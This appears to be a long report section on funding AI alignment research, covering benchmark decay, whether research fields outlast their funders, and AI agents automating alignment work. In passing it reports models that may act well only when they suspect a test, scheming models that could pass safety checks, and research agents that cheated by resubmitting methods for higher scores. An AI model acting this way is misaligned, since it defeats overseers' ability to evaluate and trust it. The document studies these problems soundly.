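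A negative correlation doesn't prove that a problem will last. Performance on several tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize fell as models grew, then improved again in the largest models. A high correlation might be a reason to look for a better test rather than give up on the problem. For example, tests on today's models can't rule out that honest answers will become more common as models learn more facts, then less common once models can deceive people successfully.

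The funder should also use model organisms to check that the benchmark detects the flaw it is meant to measure. If a test for hidden goals gives a good score to a model that was deliberately given one, the test's correlation with anything else doesn't matter. Poser and AuditBench include such models.

Like prizes, leaderboards are a poor fit for some problems, such as finding a precise definition of honesty.

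### Benchmarks that wear out

TREC and CASP ran for decades and ImageNet's contest lasted eight years, but a new AI benchmark may last eight months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

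Companies compete hard on the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 measures, so a benchmark for a neglected problem might last longer. But a funder who spends a year choosing a team and another waiting for its dataset could still end up with a test that every new model passes. Scores from the two setups also differed by nearly 30 points, so two groups can get very different results from the same model unless they agree on the software they run it with.

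Test sets have also become harder to keep hidden. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* points out that models now train on huge amounts of internet material, so an evaluator can't be sure what a model was trained on. A worse model may score higher because its training data happened to resemble the test.

CASP avoids both problems by using new proteins each time, and TREC kept adding tracks. An alignment funder could do the same by paying a small team to write new tests, keep them private and retire the old ones. Judging by what TREC and CASP spent, this might cost $600,000 to $1.5 million a year, plus the computing needed to run large models. That is considerably more than posting a dataset once, but the dataset may be worthless by the time a research community forms around it.

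Fresh questions don't help when a model recognises that it is being tested. Developers and governments often judge safety by how a model behaves in invented situations, and a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get an excellent score. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the UK government's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do elsewhere, although the result doesn't show that the model was behaving better than usual.

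The problem is less severe for benchmarks that score a safety method. Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know it is there however well the model behaves during the test, so they can count how often each method finds it. A funder now starting a benchmark for a neglected alignment problem should probably prefer this kind, although a method that finds planted flaws may still miss ones that arise naturally.

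## Whether research communities outlast their funding

A shared test can hold a research community together for decades if somebody keeps funding it, but most founding funders eventually stop. What their money achieved then depends partly on persistence, meaning how far people, organisations and work on the problem continue after the money ends.

Suppose a foundation spends $2 million a year for five years on a neglected problem. If the work stops when the grant ends, the foundation has bought five years of research for $10 million. If others pay for the work to continue at half the pace for another ten years, the foundation has helped produce twice as much research. The gain is smaller if those later funders would otherwise have paid for something nearly as useful.

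### Four levels of persistence

A community can survive in one sense and die in another, so it helps to measure four levels separately.

| Level | A simple measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Whether the centre still operates | It may have changed subject |
| People | Share of the original researchers still working on the problem | Their students may have replaced them |
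| Papers | Publications on the problem each year | Papers appear years after the work |
| Question | Whether anyone is still trying to answer it | The work may continue under another name |

A hypothetical centre employs ten theorists who study AI debate and publish 20 papers a year. Five years after its funding ends, the centre has closed. Four of the theorists build products at AI companies, and three have returned to ordinary complexity theory. The other three teach at universities, where they and six students publish 15 papers a year on debate. Although 70% of the original theorists have left the field, the number of papers has fallen by only a quarter, and nine people are working on debate.

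The centre might instead have kept all ten theorists by taking money from a company that wanted its customer service agents tested. An evaluator who counted organisations and jobs would report complete success, though nobody was studying debate any more.

Persistence isn't always a good thing. If somebody proves that debate can't work, most of the theorists should find another problem.

### What a fair test needs

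A fair test needs a comparison group, because researchers change topics and centres close even when no funder has left. If 40% of a fund's grantees still work on its problem after five years, that is impressive if only 5% of similar researchers without grants do, but meaningless if 40% do.

Testing whether a research community outlasted its funding requires a date when the money stopped. Final grants often run for another year or two, and papers come out two or three years after the research, so a field can look active for some time after its funding has ended. The sample also has to be drawn from a list of everyone who was funded, because a survey of organisations that still exist would miss the failures.

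Few studies meet all these conditions. A study comparing the Alignment Project's winners with its unfunded finalists could eventually be a good one, since a second round is unlikely.

### Engineering centres after their grants ended

The most systematic evidence on organisations comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which has funded Engineering Research Centers at universities since 1985. Each centre brings researchers from several disciplines together with companies to work on one kind of technology. NSF stops funding a centre after ten or eleven years and expects it to support itself.

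*Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) found that 27 of the 33 centres whose NSF funding had ended, or 82%, were still operating. The ERC Association's *Major Impacts on Academic Engineering* gives almost the same rate for 2019, when 39 of 47 still existed. The number that hadn't survived rose only from six to eight in those nine years, although the older centres had by then gone without NSF's money for a long time.

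The 2010 survey lists only five of the original six centres as disbanded. The sixth, at MIT, had won a second NSF award and merged into a new centre on a closely related subject, which was still active. According to the ERC Association, the collaboration between biologists and engineers there helped create a new discipline, biological engineering.

But these rates cover only centres that completed their full term. NSF had set up 54 centres by the end of 2009. It was still supporting 15 and had finished supporting 33, so six must have dropped out early. Counting all six as failures lowers the survival rate to 69%. That is slightly too low, because at least one centre that failed its third-year review was still thriving in 2018 with support from industry.

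Most of the surviving centres had shrunk. More than 70% had less money than before, and the median centre received about $2 million a year from all sources. In the programme's more generous years, NSF alone had given each centre an average of more than $4 million. Among the centres that answered, 62% had fewer academics and 57% had fewer graduate students. Two of the 27 surviving centres had only one or two academics left.

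Most centres also did more short-term, applied research as they came to rely on companies. NSF had paid for the things that were hardest to fund otherwise, such as basic research, shared equipment and undergraduate projects. The directors told Williams and Lewis that companies valued long-term research but mostly wouldn't pay for it. An earlier study of the same programme suggested that strong industry support could make it harder for a centre to keep its original character.

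Williams and Lewis also compared the ten centres that seemed to have done best with the eight that had struggled most. Eight of the ten successful centres had planned to carry on much as before, compared with three of the eight struggling ones. Sticking to a proven subject may have helped, but centres in trouble also have more reason to change their plans. Many of the earliest centres spent much of their last few years applying for a second NSF award, which hardly any got. NSF later reduced its payments over the final two years and made centres write a plan for supporting themselves by the sixth year.

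The 82% survival rate is a poor guide to how many of an alignment funder's grantees would survive. NSF typically supplied between a third and a half of a centre's money, so universities and companies were already paying for much of the work when NSF funding ended. The study also has no comparison group. The natural one would be the universities that nearly won a centre, since some may have built something similar anyway.

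### A short training and a long career

The evidence on people is stronger. During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could meet their draft obligation by training in research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and many competed for places. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975, comparing those who attended with applicants who had passed the first screening but didn't get a place.

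The doctors who attended were about twice as likely to take a research-focused job afterwards, and less likely to give up research later for purely clinical work. Over their careers they published more, won more grants and trained more people who became successful researchers. They also kept a recognisable style of research that moved between the laboratory and the patient.

This comparison is better than anything in the survey of engineering centres, but it isn't an experiment. NIH may have picked applicants for qualities that don't show up in their records, such as enthusiasm for research. The trainees also entered a growing profession with plenty of jobs in academic medicine, whereas someone who spends two years learning the theory of AI debate may find no job in it.

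Established scientists tend to drift back to their old topics when a themed grant ends, but Azoulay and colleagues found that early training affected the direction of people's research for decades. If that holds for alignment, a funder who cares about persistence should spend more on early-career researchers than a funder who wants a theorem in two years. At $100,000 a year each, $1 million would train five of them for two years.

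### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

In February 2021 the MacArthur Foundation told its grantees that it would stop funding work on nuclear weapons. The field, which consists mainly of policy research and advocacy, had long depended on MacArthur. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's earlier spending on nuclear security at $460 million over three decades.

Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear security, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or nearly a third. MacArthur estimated its own share at around 45%. It was one of very few major funders for some of the smaller organisations.

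MacArthur had commissioned an assessment that found no clear path from its grants to its goals in the time it had allowed. Grantees replied that arms control takes decades, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. The decision surprised them, but they were grateful for how MacArthur carried it out. The foundation gave them about three years' notice and roughly $30 million in final grants, including $12.8 million in flexible support for ten organisations that the rest of the field relied on.

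The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which used interviews to follow the exit until July 2024, reports that nearly half of those ten organisations had found some replacement money, but most worried about keeping up their existing work. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of the lack of money and poor working conditions. A funder that spends years recruiting newcomers and then leaves could easily lose them first.

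Toma had predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Nobody seems to have counted the field's staff before and after, so it is hard to say whether that happened. Toma also expected a new funder, Longview Philanthropy, to give about $10 million a year, which would have left a gap of only $5 million.

In April 2025 Longview, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and two other donors set up a joint fund for work on nuclear risks. It started with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). The fund drew nearly 500 applications in its first open call and awarded 12 projects a total of $5.44 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

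The large number of applications suggests that many people still want to work on nuclear risk if somebody pays them. But project grants averaging about $450,000 are a poor substitute for the flexible money that kept organisations open. Some of the fund's members were also already supporting the field, so not all of the money is new. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made nuclear war a much more prominent subject, which may have reduced the effects of MacArthur's exit.

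### The Sloan Foundation leaves two fields

The Sloan Foundation usually backs a new field for a limited time. It began a biosecurity programme in 2000, a year before the anthrax attacks in the United States, and ended it in 2010 after spending $44.1 million. The programme's main research centre, at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, survived and later moved to Johns Hopkins University. It is now called the Center for Health Security.

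Federal spending on biodefence grew more than twentyfold over the same decade. The Sloan Foundation says its programme contributed to this by drawing attention to biological threats, though the anthrax attacks were surely a much bigger cause. Sloan appeared to have left the field to a far richer funder. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity* reports that the US government was spending nearly $6 billion a year by 2012, and describes philanthropic involvement as quite limited.

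The government's money didn't cover everything that Sloan's had. When Open Philanthropy gave the centre $16 million in 2017, it said there had been little recent work explicitly on global catastrophic biological risks, and limited independent research on biosecurity policy. So for some years the centre survived and the wider field was well funded, but the question Open Philanthropy cared about most got little attention. Open Philanthropy's later spending made up for some of that. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* now reports total giving of more than $260 million in the area.

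Sloan's other field was the microbiology of buildings, meaning the microbes that live in places such as homes, vehicles and water pipes. Starting in 2004, it spent about $51 million over 15 years to bring microbiologists together with engineers and architects. Sloan Foundation's *Microbiology of the Built Environment* lists among its aims dedicated money from federal agencies and a research community that would outlast the programme.

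Hicks, Coil and colleagues (2019), in *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding*, examined whether a community had formed. They identified 307 Sloan-funded publications and mapped who had written papers with whom, then did the same for 698 other researchers who published often in the same journals. The share of all possible pairs of Sloan-funded authors who had written a paper together peaked at about 10%, compared with less than 2.5% of pairs in the comparison group.

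Part of this difference comes from how Hicks and colleagues chose the two groups. They picked the first group for writing Sloan-funded papers, often together, and the second for publishing a lot in the same journals, whatever the subject. The funded authors did become more closely connected over time, which is better evidence that Sloan helped a community form. But the data stop in 2018, when the programme was winding down, so they can't show whether the community lasted.

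Other signs are inconclusive. Three federal agencies helped Sloan pay for a study of the field, the National Academies' *Microbiomes of the Built Environment* (2017), but funding a study is a much smaller commitment than funding a research programme. In November 2019 researchers met at Cold Spring Harbor to discuss, among other things, how to keep up the field's momentum, but Sloan paid for that meeting too (agenda, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, *Microbiology of the Built Environment*, 2019). Sloan's last grant to a centre it had founded at the University of Oregon was partly meant to help the centre find a way to finance itself through links with industry (Sloan Foundation, *University of Oregon*).

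A few months after the Cold Spring Harbor meeting, the COVID-19 pandemic drew wide interest to indoor air, so any later growth in the field could be due to the pandemic. Hicks and colleagues published their code and their list of papers, so somebody could extend the comparison to 2026 with little work, ideally leaving out papers on COVID-19.

### The FTX Future Fund

MacArthur gave three years' notice and Sloan's programmes ended gradually, but the FTX Future Fund ended without notice. It launched in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and by September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. FTX collapsed in November. The fund's staff resigned and said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

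After FTX collapsed, grantees who had hired people with promised funding had to find money for those salaries elsewhere. FTX's creditors could also try to recover grants that had already been paid. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, eventually agreed to return about $27 million. Open Philanthropy and other donors limited the damage by inviting affected grantees to apply for replacement funding.

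The FTX Future Fund existed for less than a year, so it had little time to build a community of its own. There is no good estimate of its share of alignment funding, or of how many of its grantees left the field. The growth of AI safety research after 2022 doesn't show whether research communities outlast their funding, because OpenAI released ChatGPT, which got many people interested in AI, in the same month that FTX collapsed.

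### Founders who stay too long

Some communities may persist in a form that discourages newcomers. The best evidence is a study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin of the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died. After the deaths, outsiders' papers in those fields rose by about 8% compared with similar fields whose leading figure was still alive.

Outsiders were slower to enter fields where the remaining researchers were a close-knit group, or where the star's collaborators held influential positions at journals and on grant committees. A small circle can therefore control a field even after its founder has gone. The evaluators of MacArthur's exit noticed something similar in nuclear security, where the same people had led the field for decades and newcomers struggled to establish themselves.

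This seems to conflict with the history of fields like molecular biology and behavioural economics, where one person stayed in charge for a decade or more. But those people were mostly running funding programmes, and a new field has hardly anyone else who could lead it. The learning-theoretic agenda had three researchers in 2025, so losing its founder would endanger it far more than the founder staying too long.

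The risk increases with the amount of funding. Resolution plans to become much larger than the existing groups in alignment theory, and it will also give grants to outsiders. If it succeeds, most people who could review a proposal in alignment theory may be its staff, its grantees or their former students. Resolution's funder could reduce this risk by separately funding a few groups with no connection to Resolution, and by limiting how long anyone can serve on a grant committee.

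### A second funder and permanent jobs

These cases are too few and too different to show which conditions make a community last, but they give reasons to think some conditions are more likely to help than others.

Theoretical neuroscience had a second funder and permanent jobs. In 1994 the Sloan Foundation gave $7 million over three years to centres at five institutions, mainly to turn young physicists and mathematicians into neuroscientists. It renewed the grants once. A Sloan officer then persuaded the inventor Jerome Swartz to take over the funding, and Swartz's foundation added centres at six more institutions.

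The Swartz Foundation is now closing the programme for lack of money, according to The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support*. More than 100 postdoctoral researchers have been through it. One professor recalls that only a handful of places did such work at the start, and says every major research university now probably has somebody with the skills. Most of the people who gave this account are former grantees, and faster computers would have helped the field in any case. Still, it is a good example of a community that no longer seems to need its founders.

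The fellowships were well designed for people changing fields. Fellows brought their own money, so a laboratory head could take on a physicist who knew no biology without risking a research grant. A laboratory that pays a new researcher from its main grant needs results quickly.

A second funder is most useful if it wants the same question answered. In biosecurity, a government with billions of dollars still left out some of the work that mattered most to Open Philanthropy. A founding funder who hopes to hand over a problem should ask exactly what the successor intends to fund.

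Permanent university posts are valuable because the university keeps paying the salary, and they give students someone to learn from. But professors can change subject whenever they like, so someone may keep the post and stop working on the problem. A regular course is harder to drop. The engineering centres had led to 54 new degree programmes by 2018, and an education programme that the university valued was one of the things that seemed to help a centre survive.

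### Employers, tools and meetings

Employers who want a research community's skills can keep its members in work, but they can also change what those people work on. At many of the engineering centres, company money supported the organisation but drew it toward short-term projects. When companies neglect a problem, they may be eager to hire the researchers who study it but have very little interest in the answers.

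Cheap shared tools are easier to keep going than salaries. The Sloan buildings programme's list of resources includes QIIME, a free program for analysing microbes that researchers use on samples from guts, soil and oceans as well as buildings. A tool like this can last because other fields need it, even if its original subject fades. A library of computer-checked proofs for AI debate would probably survive longer if other mathematicians could use it too, though somebody would still have to maintain it.

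A journal or regular meeting gives people a reason to stay in touch. The neuroscience centres brought their staff and fellows together every year, and cognitive science kept its journal and society after Sloan left. But nuclear security has plenty of publications and events, and its evaluators still thought the field lacked a shared identity. Meetings also cost money, and when the funder of research on the microbiology of buildings was leaving, it was still paying for that field's meeting. A yearly workshop attached to a large conference would probably be enough for a group of 20 alignment researchers.

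### What this means for alignment

Alignment research depends on its largest philanthropic funder even more than nuclear security did on MacArthur. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of what the nine largest foundations expect to spend on AI safety in 2026, and its share of the funding for some theoretical subproblems is probably much higher. It shows no sign of leaving, but MacArthur's grantees didn't expect MacArthur to leave either.

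If a problem's only funder has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the problem has about a 35% chance of keeping its support for ten years. Adding a second funder that is equally likely to leave, but for unrelated reasons, raises the chance that at least one remains after ten years to about 58%.

Alignment funders will often withdraw for related reasons. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth and the fortunes of Anthropic's founders and staff both depend on the value of AI companies, and a crash could also hurt other donors with money in technology shares. Several foundations draw on Dustin Moskovitz's money, so grants from two of them give less protection than they appear to. A government or a university would be a better second source, even if it gave less.

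Jobs at AI companies make the alignment research community look more secure than it is. A mathematician who loses a grant for work on debate can probably find a well-paid job within months, but that job might be improving a chatbot, or doing safety research that the company would have paid for anyway. An evaluator who checked only whether former grantees had jobs, or even jobs in AI safety, might wrongly conclude that the community had survived.

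Sometimes a company hires a researcher and also takes on the problem they were working on, as Anthropic did with model organisms. That is a success for the original funder. To find out whether researchers have stayed with the problem or left it, a funder could ask its former grantees once a year which problem they spend most of their time on.

University posts would probably do the most to keep researchers on a problem that companies don't want solved. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need $5 million to cover a professor's $200,000 salary permanently. Paying only the first five years' salary, on condition that the university keeps the post afterwards, would cost $1 million, so the same $5 million would pay for five posts at different universities. The funder could also ask each university to offer a course on the subject, so that teaching could continue if the professor lost interest.

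Students need protection in case the funder leaves early. MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation should have a concrete plan for ending its funding from the start. Even three years' notice is too short for someone who has just begun a five-year doctorate. A programme that supports ten students, two in each year of the course, has committed to funding up to 30 more student-years, or $3 million at $100,000 a year. Giving the universities that money in advance makes it far less likely that a student will have to drop out if the funder leaves or goes bankrupt.

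## Funding research when AI can do part of it

University posts and five-year doctorates take years to produce results, and some funders doubt that there is time. Weaver's programme in molecular biology began 20 years before anyone worked out the structure of DNA, and the Canadian neural network programme ran for eight years before its members won over other machine learning researchers. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives within a few years, a research community founded today may mature too late to help. AI systems also do a growing share of research themselves, so a funder might decide to stop building communities and buy results instead.

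The history only partly supports this argument. Fields take a decade or more to mature, but useful work can come much sooner. Hinton's group published its method for training deep networks two years into the Canadian programme, and the laboratories that the Rockefeller Foundation recruited had a DNA map of rice after four years.

### How soon AI might arrive

In 2025 Coefficient Giving set up a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams plan for a range of possible arrival dates, and the head of the programme thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer to arrive.

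Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when a commercial AI system would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. The experts' forecasts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier.

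These dates offer alignment funders limited reassurance, because AI could take over most alignment research while still failing at many other desk jobs. The panel also seems to have underestimated near-term progress. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

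### How the date changes the grant

Suppose a funder has $1 million. It could pay five experienced researchers $200,000 each for a year, which buys five researcher-years of work. Or it could pay for five two-year fellowships at $100,000 a year. The fellows do little independent work while they train, but three of them then stay on the problem with other funders' money. That money could have funded other research, so each later year of their work counts as half a researcher-year.

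| Years until AI takes over the research | Immediate grant (researcher-years) | Fellowships (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 | 27 |

The fellowships overtake the grant after a little more than five years. If the funder thinks three years and 20 years are equally likely, the fellowships produce about 14 researcher-years on average, nearly three times as many as the grant.

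But a year of work is probably worth more if AI comes soon, because researchers will do less work in total. At a constant pace, a field does about seven times as much work in 20 years as in three. If returns are logarithmic, as in the neglectedness formula, each researcher-year is worth about seven times as much in the three-year case, which makes the two options almost equal. A funder this uncertain has good reason to fund some of each.

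The grant also depends on finding five experienced researchers who are available. If they already work on alignment and would only get a raise, the grant adds very little. Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. Its AI and biosecurity programme made most of its grants above $20 million in 2026.

### How much research AI already does

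Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but wasn't fully autonomous in any part of it. The estimate in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* relies on ratings by the company's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

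METR, an outside research group, also found a speed-up. After examining Anthropic for 11 weeks, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes the result hard for others to check. The report still moved many people toward shorter timelines, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

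Most of the research that AI does isn't on safety. In a sample week in July, safety work got about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of that used for research AI carried out itself. These figures are conservative because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

The clearest example of AI solving problems set by people is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems, which is remarkable given how little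 prompting it received.

### Why problems with checkable answers come first

An AI system can be useful for research even if most of its attempts fail, as long as it is easy to check which ones worked. A proof checker verifies proofs of theorems, and a benchmark can measure whether a training method works.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy. Teams of five agents worked on one failure at a time. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat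 the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

The comparison is biased in the agents' favor because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. But agents cost much less per hour, at about $4 in model use compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The agents' figure leaves out the cost of the computers that train the models.

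Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

The agents need a benchmark to optimise, and a new or rare failure may not have one. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

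### What becomes scarce

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "crisp" if it has a clear test of success and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a model organism shows about a much more capable system, or combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk.

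Suppose ten AI-written papers all suggest that a new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper independently halves the odds, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But the papers might all rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If a scheming model would pass all ten papers' tests whenever the theory is wrong, the chance of scheming is about 9%. The 0.1% estimate would then be too low by a factor of about 90, even if each paper were careful and honest.

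AI researchers may make such errors harder to catch. Agents that share the same training are likely to share blind spots. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the proposed methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. Scores still rose, but it would be worrying if the approach had a flaw that the benchmarks missed. This strengthens OpenAI's argument for outside research that is "uncorrelated" with its own.

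Fuzzy work that relies on judgement also limits how much AI can speed up a project. If proofs and experiments take 60% of the time and judgement takes 40%, making the proofs and experiments ten times faster makes the whole project only about 2.2 times faster. Even if they were instant, the project would be only 2.5 times faster. The Decoder reports a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where AI writes code faster than people can review it.

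A funder should therefore count AI labour when estimating how neglected a problem is. AI agents could remove most of the advantage of funding a small, measurable problem, as the companies' money did in the earlier worked example, even if nobody hires a researcher or announces a grant. A problem with no agreed measure of success is more likely to stay neglected.

Judgement may not stay scarce for long, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried tasks from Epoch's own work and none met the standard Epoch expects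 of its employees.

### Resolution's case for automating theory

Resolution, the new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is betting that AI can speed up alignment theory more reliably than it can speed up purely experimental work. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, whereas an experiment shows how a model behaved in one setting. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They want AI agents to alternate between proofs and experiments, so that a false result would have to pass both mathematical and experimental checks.

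One goal is an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method, such as debate, reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms. Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for neural networks. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, and then to change how people train AI so that the assumptions come closer to being true.

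That plan leaves a lot of fuzzy work. AI can help with the proof, but someone has to judge whether the assumptions are close enough to reality for the theorem to mean anything. Resolution accepts this, and suggests that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. It says that AI models are not yet as good as the best human researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving. It hopes to collect data on how its experts make such choices to train better models.

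Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems don't try to sabotage the work. Two of its founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, are among Bowkis's co-authors, so they know the objections well. Automation still seems a reasonable bet as part of a larger portfolio, because theory has unusually good ways to reject bad work. But it would be risky to treat a growing number of correct theorems as evidence that an actual AI system is safe.

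### What a funder buys

Computing power is the easiest thing for a funder to buy. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI models that help with reasoning, and on processors for small and medium-sized experiments. Access to unreleased models may be harder to arrange than money. Resolution expects AI companies to share these models only with organisations that have good security, which is expensive for a small group.

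Precise problem statements are harder to get. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems because mathematicians had already written them down, but alignment has no comparable list. Careless statements are already a risk with prizes, and they are more dangerous when an AI system is looking for the proof. If the definitions accidentally let a debate's judge recognise every lie, the system may quickly find a valid proof that doesn't apply to real debates.

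The third thing to fund is people who can check results. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). About 400 manuscripts came without it. If each took an expert a week to check, one person would need about eight years. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error, a mistake that a careful reader can find. Experiments need checking too. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method for another chance at a higher score.

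As a rough guess, a funder with $1 million for the theory of debate could spend:

- $400,000 on two experienced theorists who write 50 precise problem statements
- $200,000 on computing, or $4,000 per problem
- $400,000 on four early-career researchers who check and explain the results.

At OpenAI's success rate of 9%, this would produce four or five results in a year, though alignment problems may be much harder or easier than the ones OpenAI chose. The theorists should start first because they need months to understand the subject. The funder can buy computing power in a day and will probably get more for its money if it waits.

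The early-career posts matter because the new organisations may not provide them. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and it admits that this could reduce their opportunities. Students have traditionally learned judgement by working through small proofs and experiments, which AI can increasingly do. If nobody pays students to learn by checking and improving AI's work, the field could run short of people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

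### When an AI system wins the prize

There is little evidence yet on what happens to a research community when an AI system solves the problem it was funded to work on, but the effect on prizes is easier to predict. If AI cuts the cost of a serious attempt from $25,000, as in the earlier example, to $1,000, a $100,000 prize can support 100 entries instead of four. At two hours per entry, a judge would need five working weeks to read them all, and many might be nearly identical because the entrants had used the same few models.

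A funder with a problem whose solutions can be checked should try it on several leading models before announcing a prize. If one of them solves it, the funder saves most of the money. If they all fail, the prize is more likely to reward something a person adds. The best thing about the alignment prizes was that they found talented people. A contest that AI can win does this less well, because a winning proof may show only that the entrant could afford more computing power.

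Benchmarks have a somewhat better precedent in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, which continued after AlphaFold's victories because its organisers could move on to harder structures. But AlphaFold was a specialised system, and its developers could explain to other teams how they had built it. If a general-purpose model quickly solves an alignment benchmark, there may be no team that can explain how it was done, and the losing teams will have less reason to meet.

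Funders could reward the work that remains, such as finding an error in an AI-written proof, explaining it more simply, or showing that the problem's definition missed something important. They could also require every entry to include a readable account of its method. Chen and colleagues made their agents write a short paper before seeing any results, so the agents couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

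The AI agents may also have benefited from a kind of community. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where the five agents read each other's results, the improvement on sycophancy fell from 23% to 17% of the maximum possible, though this was a single run. If an AI system solves the funded problem, a good sign for a human community would be that several groups are using the solution to pose new problems a year later.
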